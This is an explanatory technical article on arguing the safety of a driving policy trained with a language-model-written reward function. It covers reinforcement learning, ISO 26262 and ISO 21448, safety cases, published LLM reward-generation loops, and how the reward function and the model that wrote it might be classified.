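# Arguing the safety of a machine-written reward function in an automotive safety case

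## Background: reward functions and automotive safety cases

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. The software acts, a formula called the reward function scores each step, and a training algorithm adjusts the software to raise its scores. Engineers have usually written the reward function by hand, but a large language model can now write it. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. A manufacturer that wants to sell a car that learned to drive using a machine-written reward function must explain to an assessor why the car is safe enough.

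### Reinforcement learning

At each step, the driving software receives the state, a description of the vehicle's situation that includes its speed, its position in the lane and the distance to the vehicle ahead. The software chooses an action, such as braking or changing lane, and a new state follows. The reward function assigns that step a single number, the reward. The policy is the trained network that maps the vehicle's observations to driving actions. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) defines it more exactly as a mapping from each state to a probability distribution over actions.

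Training adjusts the policy to increase the return, which is the sum of the rewards over a whole drive, rather than just the reward of the next step. Because traffic varies between drives, the algorithm compares policies by their expected return, which in practice it estimates by averaging over many drives.

The following example uses invented numbers. A motorway driving policy chooses an action once per second on a 10 km trip. The speed limit is 100 km/h, so a trip at the limit takes 360 steps. At each step, the policy receives a reward equal to its speed divided by the limit. It loses 0.5 per metre from the lane centre, 1 if the time gap to the vehicle ahead is under one second, and 0.2 for a lane change. A collision ends the trip and incurs a penalty of 100 in the language model's first draft of the reward function and 1,000 in its second. Each component, together with its weight, is called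 a reward term.

A flawless trip at the limit returns 360. A trip that ends in a collision after 300 clean steps returns 200 under the first draft and −700 under the second. One policy drives flawlessly on 99 trips in 100 and has that collision on the other. A second policy never collides, but it changes lanes twice per trip to make room for merging traffic. The lane changes reduce its return by 0.4, and eight steps at an average of one metre from the lane centre reduce it by another 4.

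| Constructed policy | Expected return, collision penalty 100 | Expected return, collision penalty 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Collides on 1 trip in 100 | 358.4 | 349.4 |
| Never collides, makes room twice per trip | 355.6 | 355.6 |

Under the first draft of the reward function, training favours the policy that crashes. A better training algorithm would only find that policy more reliably. Knox and colleagues make the general point that a perfect optimiser is only as good as the measure it optimises.

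Getting the weights right is hard because driving has many outcomes that matter and the return combines them into one number. Knox and colleagues list progress, time, collisions, obedience to the law, fuel, wear, passenger comfort and effects on people outside the car, and somebody has to decide how much each is worth relative to the others. Designers also tend to add terms for how they think a car should drive, hoping it will learn faster. Knox and colleagues examined 19 published studies and found that 13 clearly did this, for instance by rewarding cars for staying near the lane centre or for not changing lanes. The constructed example has both of these terms, which is why the policy that makes room is at a disadvantage.

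The discount factor, written γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The return then becomes

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀ is the reward at the first step. With γ = 1 nothing shrinks, and this has an odd consequence in the constructed example. A car at 50 km/h needs 720 steps and earns 0.5 at each, so it too collects 360, and the formula gives it no reason to drive faster. With γ = 0.99, the trip at 100 km/h returns about 97 and the trip at 50 km/h about 50. The same setting shrinks a 100-point collision that lies 100 steps ahead to about 37 points. The discount factor has changed what training asks for, although the text of the reward function is the same. For this reason the object under review has to be the whole reward specification: the reward function plus the discount factor, the time step and the conditions that end an episode (one training drive).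 Knox and colleagues treat a missing description of any of these as a warning sign.

Reinforcement learning uses the reward function during training. The vehicle then runs the trained policy and does not need to compute a reward. In conventional motion planning, a very similar formula, the cost function, can run in the car and rank possible paths as it drives. If someone raises the collision penalty in the reward function from 100 to 1,000 after training, the car will behave exactly as before until the developer trains a new policy and installs it. An inspector who reads the vehicle's software will not find the penalty there, because the effects of the reward function are spread over the weights of a network. An argument about the reward function therefore supports a claim about the car's behavior only if it is joined to an argument about training.

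### What ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 cover

Two standards from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) together cover most of the safety work on vehicle electronics. ISO 26262 deals with functional safety, which its vocabulary part, ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), limits to hazards caused by malfunctions in electrical or electronic systems, such as a failed sensor, a flipped memory cell, or a programming error that makes the code depart from its specification.

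Work under ISO 26262 starts with a hazard analysis and risk assessment. Engineers list how a malfunction could make the vehicle dangerous and rate each resulting event on three scales. Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries). Exposure, or how often the vehicle is in a situation where the malfunction would matter, runs from E0 to E4. Controllability runs from C0 to C3, where C3 means that the driver or other people involved could hardly avert the harm. A table in Part 3 of the standard converts the ratings into an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) from A to D, with D the most demanding. Engineers often remember the table as a sum of the three numbers, where 10 gives D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. A lower sum, or a zero on any scale, gives no ASIL, and ordinary quality management is enough.

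Suppose a fault stops the motorway car from braking for slower traffic at 100 km/h. The crash could kill (S3), the car follows other traffic for much of its working life (E4), and nobody on board is watching the road (C3). The ratings add up to 10, which gives level D. If an attentive driver could usually brake in time, C3 might drop to C2 and the level to C.

Engineers then assign each hazard a safety goal, a top-level requirement such as "the vehicle shall not fail to brake for slower traffic". *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (Salay and Czarnecki, 2018) describes how they refine the goal into functional, technical and finally hardware and software requirements, which inherit its ASIL. The ASIL determines how rigorous the work must be, including which testing techniques the team uses and which documents it produces. The principle is that enough rigour in development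 reduces the remaining risk to an acceptable level.

That principle is hard to apply to trained networks. Salay and Czarnecki estimated how many of the software methods in ISO 26262 remain usable, weighting each by how strongly the standard recommends it. If engineers have a specification but cannot interpret the network, 26% of the verification methods and 97% of the testing methods remain usable. If they can interpret the software but have no specification, about half of each remain usable. The study covered supervised learning, in which software learns from labelled examples, but Salay and Czarnecki expect many of the findings to hold for other kinds of machine learning. If so, a safety team with a reinforcement-learned policy will have to rely heavily on tests and will need something definite to test against.

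A second gap exists even without networks. According to its companion standard, ISO 26262 "assumes that the intended functionality is safe". But a car can do exactly what its designers specified, with every part working, and still hurt somebody. ISO (2022) published ISO 21448, *Safety of the intended functionality* (SOTIF), for such cases. ISO/PAS 8800 covers AI elements in the vehicle.

The central term in ISO 21448 is functional insufficiency, which has two forms. A performance insufficiency is a technical limit, such as the range of a sensor. An insufficiency of specification is a specification, possibly incomplete, that contributes to hazardous behaviour. Either can cause harm only when a triggering condition, a specific feature of a traffic scenario, activates it. In one of the standard's examples, an emergency braking system on a highway mistakes a road sign for a vehicle and brakes.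 The insufficiency is the system's poor recognition, and the triggering condition is the circumstance that led to the mistake.

The standard sorts scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. Developers can test known hazardous scenarios directly, but they have to search for unknown ones through long road trials, varied simulation and monitoring after release. They also set an acceptance criterion for the remaining risk, such as a rate of accidents per kilometre derived from traffic statistics.

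ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 can cover different causes of the same hazard. In *Safety of the Intended Functionality of Lane-Centering and Lane-Changing Maneuvers*, Becker, Brewer and Yount (2020) applied ISO 26262 and an early version of ISO 21448 to a generic system that drives itself on motorways and hands control back to a human when necessary. One hazard they list is a lane change into an occupied space. A broken radar could cause this, which falls under ISO 26262. A working radar could also cause it if its tracking software loses a motorcycle between two lorries, which falls under ISO 21448.

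A recent incident shows the second kind of cause on real roads. On 18 May 2026, seven driverless cars operated by Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, drove between cones into closed freeway lanes with active construction in the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo said, as quoted in InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis*, that the system was "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards", had failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. In June the company recalled the software in up to 3,871 vehicles, according to NHTSA, the US road safety regulator.

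ISO 26262 would apply if a failed computer had steered the cars through the cones, but Waymo named no broken part in its explanation. Failure to recognise a construction zone is a performance insufficiency, and the closed lane is the triggering condition. The wrong priority is closer to an insufficiency of specification, because the system gave the wrong relative weights to two dangers. Waymo's knowledge of the scenario did not solve the problem. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports eleven more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 9 November, without collisions or injuries, and Waymo was still working on a remedy when it filed a further recall that month.

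The source of Waymo's priority is not public. It may have been training, hand-written planning code or something else. But a reward function with badly chosen weights would produce the same kind of fault, which is the main reason to place a badly specified reward nearer to ISO 21448. In the constructed example, a likely source of such a fault is the time-gap term, which penalises gaps under one second and treats all longer gaps alike. At 100 km/h, a one-second gap is about 28 metres. That may be enough on a dry road, but it may be too short on a wet road behind a vehicle that brakes hard. The policy will have learned to keep a longer gap only if its training included enough such cases for the collision penalty to change its behaviour. If the car then runs into the vehicle ahead, a workshop could find no defect in it. ISO 21448 includes a nearly identical example, in which an incomplete specification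 of following distance in adaptive cruise control leaves the car too close to the vehicle ahead.

Applying ISO 21448 to a reward function is an inference, and its weakness is that a reward function specifies a training problem, whereas the standard covers specifications of the vehicle and its elements. The inference is supported by the standard's treatment of derived requirements, which count as part of the specification even where a company does not call them that. The standard also notes that functional insufficiencies could be read as systematic faults, the ISO 26262 term for errors built in during development, but it keeps the two apart because they need different countermeasures. A plain coding error, such as a collision penalty with the wrong sign, would be closer to the scope of ISO 26262 than a deliberately chosen penalty of 100.

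### Safety cases

A safety case has three kinds of content: claims about the system, evidence such as test results and analyses, and an argument that explains why the evidence supports the claims. Salay and Czarnecki describe what this means under ISO 26262. The document lists the hazards and the safety goals, follows each goal down through the requirements to the verification results, and argues that the lists of hazards and requirements are complete enough. Engineers often draw the structure as a diagram of connected boxes, or nodes. A minimal constructed example for the motorway policy has three:

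- Claim: on the motorways and in the weather for which it is approved, the policy keeps enough distance to stop if the vehicle ahead brakes hard.
- Argument: the hazard analysis has identified the situations in which following too closely could cause a collision, and the policy keeps enough distance in every one of them.
- Evidence: results of simulated drives through all of those situations, and track tests that confirm the simulator's braking distances.

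An assessor would question the links in this argument, such as whether the hazard analysis included wet roads and whether the simulated car brakes like the real one. Adding a fourth box with the code of the time-gap term would provide only weak evidence for the claim. The term plainly penalises short gaps, but this shows what training discouraged, and the claim is about what the policy does.

The wording of the top claim also matters. MISRA's *Safety assurance argument context for automated driving* (2024), from the consortium behind widely used coding rules for vehicle software, proposes a top claim that "all appropriate measures have been taken" to prevent harm from the vehicle. This claim is about the developers' work, so it can be true even when the claim "The vehicle poses no unreasonable risk" is false. MISRA warns that a top claim may be false even if every claim beneath it is true,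 because the parts interact in unforeseen ways or one party relied on a wrong assumption about another's work.

Safety cases are also becoming a legal matter. On 24 June 2026, the UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted rules for driverless systems. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that the rules centre on a safety case and an audited safety management system. The binding version, draft UN Regulation No. 185, will count as adopted at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the treaty's parties object, according to the United Nations depositary notice (2026).

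A manufacturer writing a safety case for a policy with a machine-written reward must first decide what to claim. It could claim that the reward function is safe. Since a reward function cannot injure anyone directly, this can only mean that a policy that scores well on it will drive acceptably, and training may still produce a policy that scores well in simulation but drives badly on the road. The manufacturer could instead claim that the policy is safe, which is what matters to other road users and would in principle make the authorship of the reward irrelevant. Or it could claim that its development process can be trusted to catch a dangerous reward before it reaches a car. In that process, a language model proposes the reward, people review it, and engineers train and test the resulting policy. Each claim needs different evidence, and good evidence for one can easily be mistaken for evidence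 for another.

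## How a language model writes a driving reward

A manufacturer has to know how a language model produces a reward function before it can claim that its process would catch a dangerous one. In the published systems, the model writes several candidate rewards, a training program trains a policy on each, and the model uses the results to write new candidates. The reward function that a safety team reviews has therefore been selected over other candidates, so the review also has to cover the selection criteria.

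The method goes back to Eureka, a system for simulated robots that NVIDIA published in 2023. As Cardenoso and Caarls (2025) describe in *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks*, Eureka put the simulator's source code into the language model's prompt, generated candidate reward functions in batches, refined the best one, and told the model how each reward term had changed during training. On most of its tasks, the generated rewards outperformed those written by human experts. Han, Yang and colleagues (2024) applied a similar loop to motorway driving in *Generating and Evolving Reward Functions for Highway Driving with Large Language Models*.

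### The generation loop

The loop starts with a prompt that describes the driving task and the variables the simulator provides. Han and colleagues told the model that the car should "reach a high speed while avoiding collisions with neighbouring vehicles" and that keeping right also earns a reward. They added the source code of highway-env, a simple motorway simulator, without its reward function. *REvolve* (Hazra, Sygkounas and colleagues, 2024) gave GPT-4 a list of variables with invented names and did not mention the simulator, so that the model could not simply reproduce published code. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (Ma, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025) used Sony's racing game Gran Turismo 7, whose code is too long for a prompt, so it supplied only the names, types and comments of the variables.

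The variable list limits what every candidate can reward. If it contains no measure of road wetness, no candidate can reward a longer gap on a wet road, however capable the model is. *Orchestrate, Generate, Reflect* (Peng, Xie and colleagues, 2025) describes a partial remedy, in which a human expert decides before the next round whether to add a missing variable that the model's proposed reward term needs.

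The model then writes a batch of candidates as short Python functions. Its output is partly random, so the same prompt yields different functions each time. Hazra and colleagues generated 16 per round, and Ma and colleagues generated 10. Ma's program calls each function on random states and actions and returns any error message to the model so it can fix the code. This check catches code that does not run, but it would miss a collision penalty with the wrong sign.

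A reinforcement learning algorithm then trains one policy per candidate, using the same settings for each. In REvolve, each policy took about 50 hours to train, so five rounds of 16 candidates add up to some 4,000 hours. Ma and colleagues saved time by training only five of their ten candidates per round, each for a fifth of the usual training length. They note that these policies had probably not finished learning. A reward function can therefore be kept or rejected based on a partly trained policy.

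To pick the five, Ma and colleagues used a filter based on earlier judgements about which of two drives was better. A candidate agrees with a judgement if it gives the preferred drive the higher average reward. With P agreements in D judgements, the candidate's score is

(2P − D) / D

which is 1 for complete agreement, −1 for complete disagreement and about 0 for a function that assigns rewards at random. The filter became clearly better than guessing only after about 100 judgements. Each run collected ten per round over four rounds, so Ma and colleagues concluded that it had probably helped little.

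The trained policies then drive test episodes, and the model receives a summary of the results. Han and colleagues gave the model figures such as collision rates. Eureka's automatic feedback also lists the value of each reward term at several points in training. A collision term that moves from −1 to −0.8 to −0.4 suggests that the policy is learning to avoid collisions, while a term that never changes may be useless. In REvolve, people watched videos of the driving and ticked boxes for what was satisfactory and what needed work, and a template turned the ticks into sentences for GPT-4.

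The model uses this feedback to revise its code. Ma and colleagues allowed it to change a weight or to rewrite, delete or add a term, and asked it to make few changes. REvolve either altered one term of a reward function or combined the best terms of two functions.

A short revision can change a reward function's trade-offs, as an example from Han and colleagues shows. One version of the function takes the smallest of a collision term, a speed term and a lane term, so a crash brings the reward for that step close to zero. The other adds the three terms with weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, so a car that crashes while travelling at the right speed in the right-hand lane still earns 0.4 for that step. The task description included "a high speed" without giving a figure, but the reward falls above 28 metres per second in one version and above 30 in the other.

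Selecting a winner requires a measure of good driving that is independent of the candidates. Their own returns cannot serve, because a candidate could then win by multiplying all its weights by ten. REvolve relied on human judgement. In each round, ten evaluators compared 20 pairs of videos each, and the Elo system from chess turned their choices into ratings. If policies A and B have ratings a and b, the expected result for A is

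1 / (1 + 10^((b − a)/400))

where a win counts as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0. After the comparison, A's rating changes by 32 times the difference between the actual and the expected result. Two policies that both start at 1,500 have an expected result of 0.5, so the winner gains 16 points and the loser drops 16. A new reward function stayed in the pool if its policy rated at least as high as the average of its group.

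Ma and colleagues used a vision-language model, which processes images as well as text, for most of this judging. It agreed with human judges on 74% of pairs, while the humans agreed with each other on 79%. When the model was given only video, without numerical data about the drives, its agreement with the humans fell to 63%.

Cardenoso and Caarls also automated the criteria. In their system, LEARN-Opt, a language model writes programs that score the drives, and the system picks the winner by a vote among three such programs. The same model can write both the reward and the programs used to judge it, so a misreading of the task could appear in both and go unnoticed. All of these systems repeat the loop for a set number of rounds, and some stop early if a candidate reaches a target.

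### Results in driving and racing

Han and colleagues tested their policies in three motorway settings, from light traffic on three lanes to dense traffic on four, with 100 scenarios in each. A test counted as a success if the car had no collision within 40 decisions. The model's first reward functions did worse than the simulator's standard reward, which experts had written. After five rounds, the generated reward's average success rate was 22% higher than the expert reward's. Training used the simulator's own settings, which were optimised for the expert reward and so gave the generated one no advantage.

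The measure is weak because it counts only collisions. Anvar, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs The Way Forward?*, found that a slow car in highway-env avoids collisions more easily because the surrounding traffic pulls away from it. Han and colleagues report success rates but not speeds, so the 22% could reflect better driving, slower driving or both.

REvolve tested a harder task, driving through a simulated neighbourhood with parked cars, moving cars and animals for 1,000 time steps at about 10 metres per second. Hazra and colleagues reported in June 2024 that the best generated reward reached 0.84 on a score that combines speed, position and collisions. An expert reward with carefully tuned weights reached 0.65, a Eureka-style search with the same human feedback reached 0.72, and people driving in a simulator reached 0.90. Because of the cost, each search ran with a single random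 seed (the starting number for the random parts of training), so some of the difference may be luck.

The score also overstates how well the policies drive. Hazra and colleagues used the best reward function to train new policies in an environment with more moving traffic. These policies scored 0.68, close to the human drivers' 0.75, but the trained car lasted an average of 135 steps before a collision or another failure, while the human drivers completed all 1,000. A car trained with the expert reward lasted 71 steps.

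Reviewing reward code line by line can mislead, as one of the sample functions in REvolve shows. The function assigns −100 to a collision, under a comment about penalising collisions heavily, but its last lines limit the total reward for each step to between −1 and 1, so the collision step scores −1. The prompt had suggested using a fixed range as a helpful technique. In the constructed motorway example, the same limit would give the first draft's penalty of 100 and the second draft's penalty of 1,000 the same effect.

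Ma and colleagues set the deliberately vague goal to "win races while obeying standard motorsport racing rules and maintaining good sportsmanship". They compared their results with GT Sophy, a racing system that beats top human players and has a reward function refined by experts. They ran their loop ten times and disqualified any final policy that spent more time touching other cars or off the track than the worst of five GT Sophy policies. In the main version, a person commented on the best policy after each round. All ten runs passed, and three finished ahead of GT Sophy. When a language model wrote the comments instead, making the loop fully automatic, only three of ten runs passed, although one of them beat GT Sophy.

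All 200 reward functions from the main version dealt with collisions, track limits and progress, and 55% rewarded staying near the centre line, the kind of term that Knox and colleagues criticised in hand-written driving rewards. The functions differed mostly in their weights. Once Ma and colleagues adjusted the weights, the functions' rewards on a set of recorded drives correlated almost perfectly with those of the best function. But when they retrained a policy with one of these adjusted functions, it behaved differently, finishing higher in races but having more collisions. An assessor who compares two reward functions on stored data could miss such a difference.

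A comparison by Peng and colleagues makes it easier to see how much the reward itself contributes. They tested several systems on an overtaking task in CARLA, a detailed driving simulator. AutoReward, a later system by Han and colleagues, generates only the reward. Peng and colleagues' own system, LearningFlow, also generates the curriculum, the sequence of traffic situations used in training, usually from easy to hard. The success rates below are for dense traffic, with 100 trials per method.

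| Method tested by Peng and colleagues | Reward written by | Curriculum written by | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | Expert | None | 62% |
| Training with a curriculum | Expert | Expert | 77% |
| AutoReward, first draft | Language model | None | 48% |
| AutoReward, after five rounds | Language model | None | 70% |
| LearningFlow | Language model | Language model | 85% |
| Peng and colleagues' system | Vision-language model | Vision-language model | 93% |

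The generated reward alone raised the success rate from 62% to 70%. With 100 trials per method, chance could explain that gap. The expert's curriculum made a larger difference. AutoReward's first draft was clearly worse than the expert reward, which matches the pattern in the original highway study. Even the best system collided in 7 of its 100 trials.

Peng and colleagues also ran their policies on small robots in a laboratory, with a motion-capture system to locate them. The other results come from simulators and a racing game, so none of these results are evidence of use in production vehicles.

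### Average results and best results

A developer who runs such a loop once will probably not match the best published result. Cardenoso and Caarls ran both LEARN-Opt and Eureka ten times on each of five simulated control tasks, such as balancing a pole and making a four-legged robot run. Each run ended with one selected reward function. On every task, both systems' selected functions were on average worse than the reward that came with the simulator, though the best of the ten often beat it. For the running robot, the simulator's reward produced an average forward speed of 7.04. LEARN-Opt's ten selected functions averaged 5.30, and the best reached 8.07.

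Cardenoso and Caarls conclude that developers need several complete runs to find a good reward function. Selecting the best run makes its result look better than it should, so testing has to correct for this. Replacing the model's own criteria in LEARN-Opt with human-defined success measures raised the average for the running robot from 5.30 to 7.01.

These speeds come from retraining each winner with four new random seeds. LEARN-Opt's reward functions tended to do better with the seed from the original search than with new ones. One good policy is therefore weak evidence that its reward function will produce another good one. A manufacturer that retrains its policy for a software update would have to test the result again, even if the reward function hadn't changed.

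The tasks involved robots rather than traffic, and GPT-4.1 nano, a small, cheap model, wrote the code. The models in the driving and racing experiments date from 2023 to 2025, so current models may well write better first drafts. It is not known how much that would narrow the gap between average and best results.

### Reward code and live scoring

A language model can also act as the reward function itself. During training, it receives a description or an image of what the car has just done and returns a score, which the algorithm uses as all or part of the reward. This is attractive because some judgements are hard to write as a formula. For example, a pedestrian standing on the pavement and one stepping off it may be equally far from the car but call for different driving.

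*DriveVLM-RL* (Huang, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) uses live scoring in CARLA. One model continuously measures how well a bird's-eye view of the traffic matches descriptions of desired and undesired situations. When a simple detector finds a safety-critical object, a larger model examines several frames and describes the risk. The training program combines both results with data such as the car's speed. The paper reports a collision severity of 1.75 km/h, against 10.09 km/h for the strongest comparable method, and low collision rates even without an explicit collision penalty. Huang and colleagues remove all of these models before deployment because such models take 500 to 2,000 milliseconds to answer, and safe control of a vehicle requires an answer every 20 to 100 milliseconds.

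Anvar and colleagues are more sceptical, at least about small models that run on a single graphics card. They asked two of them, Qwen3-14B and Gemma3-12B, to rate each driving decision from 0 to 10. The prompt put avoiding collisions first but also asked for about 30 metres per second where that was safe. In one of three schemes, the total reward was

r = 0.5e + 0.5s

where e is the simulator's own reward and s is the model's rating, both on a scale from 0 to 1. After 50,000 training steps, the policy trained with Qwen3's ratings finished 57% of motorway test drives without a collision. With Gemma's ratings the figure was 99%, and with no language model it was 89%. The prompt, the formula and the training settings were the same for both models.

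The safer policy was also slower, at about 23 metres per second compared with 28. When Anvar and colleagues let the models choose the car's actions directly, Gemma avoided collisions on up to 94% of drives, but it stayed near the lowest speed on the simulator's scale and never changed lanes. They call this a conservative bias, and it persisted despite the instruction about speed. The experiment did not test reward code, and larger models might behave differently, but it suggests that in live scoring the choice of model can act like a hidden weight in the reward.

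For a safety case, the main difference is that reward code leaves behind a function that an assessor can read, run on any situation and check by hand. The assessor can see how heavily it penalizes a collision compared with a slower trip. With live scoring, that trade-off is implicit in the parameters of a large network and can't be read from them. Ma and colleagues likewise note that such methods do not produce interpretable reward functions. The developer can store the prompts, the model version and every score, but these records cover only the situations that came up in training. To learn how the model would have scored a different situation, the assessor has to query the same model again, which may be impossible if its provider has withdrawn it.

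Peng and colleagues' system falls between the two approaches. It writes the reward as code, but does so five times during one training run, with each stage continuing from the best policy of the previous one. In their printed example from the start of training, the model wrote that "Safety concerns such as collisions are minimal due to low traffic density". Its suggested rewards were 80 to 100 points for reaching the destination and at most 0.05 per step for progress. The final reward function is readable, but it does not explain the policy on its own, because the different functions used in earlier stages also shaped the policy. An assessor would need all five functions and the point at which each took effect.

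### The constructed motorway reward

The constructed motorway policy has the simplest arrangement, a single piece of reward code that stays fixed throughout each training run. The invented prompt asks for fast, safe and smooth driving on a motorway with a limit of 100 km/h. It lists five variables: the car's speed, its distance from the lane centre, the time gap to the vehicle ahead, whether a lane change has just begun and whether the car has collided. The model's first draft is:

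```
def reward(speed_kmh, offset_m, gap_s, lane_change, collision):
    if collision:
        return -100                  # the trip ends here
    r = speed_kmh / 100              # progress
    r = r - 0.5 * abs(offset_m)      # distance from lane centre
    if gap_s < 1.0:
        r = r - 1.0                  # following too closely
    if lane_change:
        r = r - 0.2                  # each lane change
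    return r
```

The rest of the reward specification is set outside the function and stays as described earlier, with a discount factor of 1.

After training with this draft, the policy collides on 1 trip in 100. The developers return that figure to the model, which changes one line in its second draft:

```
        return -1000                 # the trip ends here
```

With this penalty, the policy that never collides has the higher expected return, as in the earlier comparison. Its expected return is 355.6, while the policy that collides on 1 trip in 100 has an expected return of 359.4 − P/100 for a penalty of P, so the ranking changes at P = 380.

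That threshold depends on how often the first policy crashes. If it collides on only 1 trip in 1,000, its expected return is 359.94 − P/1,000, and the penalty would have to exceed 4,340. The second draft sets the penalty at 1,000, so it still ranks that policy above the one that never collides.

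## Classifying the reward function and the model that wrote it

Before a safety team can review the second draft of the motorway reward, it has to decide what the reward function counts as. ISO 26262 attaches different duties to requirements, designs and software tools, and ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), adds duties for training data. The contents list of ISO/PAS 8800 has no heading for reward functions, so the team has to judge the classification itself and defend it to its assessor.

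### Four possible classifications

A team might be tempted to treat the reward function as a set of safety requirements, because it may be the only written statement of what the policy should do. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, describes functions built with machine learning as "less specification-driven" than other software, and the reward function looks like the missing specification. If each reward term were a safety requirement, it would inherit an ASIL from the safety goal it serves. The time-gap term would inherit ASIL D from the goal of braking for slower traffic, and the team would have to trace the term to that goal and verify that the trained policy fulfils it.

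It is hard to say what fulfilling a reward term would mean, because a vehicle either meets a requirement or violates it, whereas a reward term only adds or subtracts points. A policy that follows too closely for five steps loses 5 points and keeps driving, without breaking any rule in the formula. Under the second draft, a policy that crashes on 1 trip in 1,000 would even score higher than one that never crashes. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) lists the inputs from which ISO/PAS 8800 recommends deriving safety requirements for an AI system. They include functional requirements, safety requirements already allocated to the system, the definition of its input space, safety analyses and insufficiencies found in operation. Reward functions are not among them and come later, when engineers turn requirements into a training problem.

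A design specification is a closer match for the reward function. *Organization of machine learning based product development as per ISO 26262* (Radlak, Szczepankiewicz and colleagues, 2019) assigned the steps of machine learning to the standard's work products, using a lane-detection network as an example. It placed requirements for the dataset and the model in the software safety requirements specification. It placed hyperparameters, the settings developers choose before training, in the software unit design specification, along with how developers optimise them. The weights in a reward function resemble hyperparameters, and the search through candidate rewards resembles their optimisation.

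With this classification, the team has to verify the reward function against higher-level requirements and control every version. BSI's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Supporting processes* lists configuration management, change management, verification and documentation among the processes in Part 8 of ISO 26262. Raising the collision penalty from 100 to 1,000 would then need a recorded reason, a new training run and new tests. Radlak and colleagues also suggest testing ten independently trained networks to see whether training gives reproducible results. They chose the number arbitrarily, but the same check would be useful for a reward function, because policies trained on the same reward can differ between random seeds.

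Engineers can normally compare an implementation with its design, but nobody can compare a policy with its reward function in this way. In Ma and colleagues' racing experiment, two reward functions scored recorded drives almost identically but produced policies that behaved differently. The precedent is also limited, because Radlak and colleagues covered only supervised learning, excluded networks that steer directly from raw sensor data, and called their proposal preliminary.

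The reward function could also count as a training input, comparable to a dataset. In supervised learning, labels set the right answer for each example, and the reward similarly determines which actions training reinforces. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) notes that machine learning shifts the focus of safety work from the implementation to data and tooling. ISO/PAS 8800 has a clause on datasets, with headings including safety analysis, requirements, design, verification, validation and maintenance. A team could adapt some of these activities to a reward function. In Radlak and colleagues' example, two people independently annotate each image and a third annotates a random tenth of the images. Similarly, two engineers could judge which of two recorded drives is better and check whether the reward function ranks them the same way.

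But a dataset is a sample, while a reward function is a rule that applies to every state, including states that nobody considered. One wrong weight can therefore affect every drive, rather than the single example that a wrong label affects. Random sampling is also a poor way to find such an error. In the constructed example, the policy that collides on 1 trip in 100 produces about one collision step in 36,000, so a reviewer who samples steps at random will hardly ever see the collision penalty applied. The comparison with a dataset works better for live scoring, where the language model's ratings are effectively labels.

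Finally, the team could classify the reward function as the output of a software tool, like compiled code. The team would then have to establish how a fault in the language model could affect the car and what would detect the fault. This is a reason to keep a generation record, which contains the prompts, model version, settings, candidates, scores and human edits behind the selected function.

This classification is too narrow on its own. If an engineer had typed the same ten lines by hand, the duties for tools would no longer apply, but the hazard would remain. It is also unclear what counts as a tool error. A compiler's correct output follows from the source code, but the constructed prompt asks for fast, safe and smooth driving. A collision penalty of 100 is one admissible reading of that request, so the model has not malfunctioned, although the result is dangerous.

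### A defensible combination

The safest course is to classify the reward specification as a design specification, keep the safety requirements outside it, and treat the language model as a tool. For the constructed motorway project, this gives:

| Item | Classification | Main duty |
|---|---|---|
| "Keep enough distance to stop if the vehicle ahead brakes hard" | Safety requirement | Verify it on the trained policy |
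| Reward code, discount factor, time step, conditions that end an episode | Design specification | Control changes and verify against the requirement |
| Traffic scenarios used in training | Dataset | Check coverage of the operational design domain |
| Language model and the software that runs the generation loop | Software tool | Determine the tool confidence level |

The operational design domain is the set of roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which the system is meant to drive.

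People should write the safety requirement before the prompt. If they write it afterwards, it may describe only what the reward already penalises, and a reward that ignores wet roads would then pass review because the requirement ignores them too. Although the reward function is not a dataset, people can still use some dataset checks on it, such as the ranking of recorded drives.

An assessor might fairly object that the design documents in ISO 26262 describe software in the vehicle, where the reward function never runs. The team should therefore present the classification as its own interpretation. The classification helps mainly by putting a short, influential piece of code under change control and review without treating a good score as proof of safety. It is also compatible with ISO 21448, since a badly weighted design can still be an insufficiency of specification.

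### The tool confidence level

Part 8 of ISO 26262 deals with tools in two steps. According to the chipmaker Renesas, clause 11.4.5 covers evaluating the tool by analysis, and clause 11.4.6 covers qualifying it. The evaluation combines two ratings, which Analog Devices, another chipmaker, explains in *ISO 26262 Essentials*.

Tool impact (TI) concerns whether a malfunctioning tool could introduce an error into a safety-related product or fail to detect one. A team chooses TI1 if it can argue that this is impossible and TI2 otherwise. Tool error detection (TD) concerns the measures that would prevent or catch a wrong output. TD1 means high confidence in them, TD2 medium confidence, and TD3 covers everything else. Together the ratings give the tool confidence level (TCL), as set out in *Tools, Integration, and ISO 26262 Ecosystem*:

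| | TD1 | TD2 | TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TI1 | TCL1 | TCL1 | TCL1 |
| TI2 | TCL1 | TCL2 | TCL3 |

A tool at tool confidence level 1 (TCL1) needs no qualification. At higher levels the team needs more evidence about the tool, although the name could suggest that a higher level means more confidence in it.

The model that wrote the motorway reward is TI2 because its errors can affect how the car drives, even though the reward function never runs in the car. A developer might argue for TI1 on the grounds that it never runs there, but the same is true of a compiler, which can still introduce errors into the software that does.

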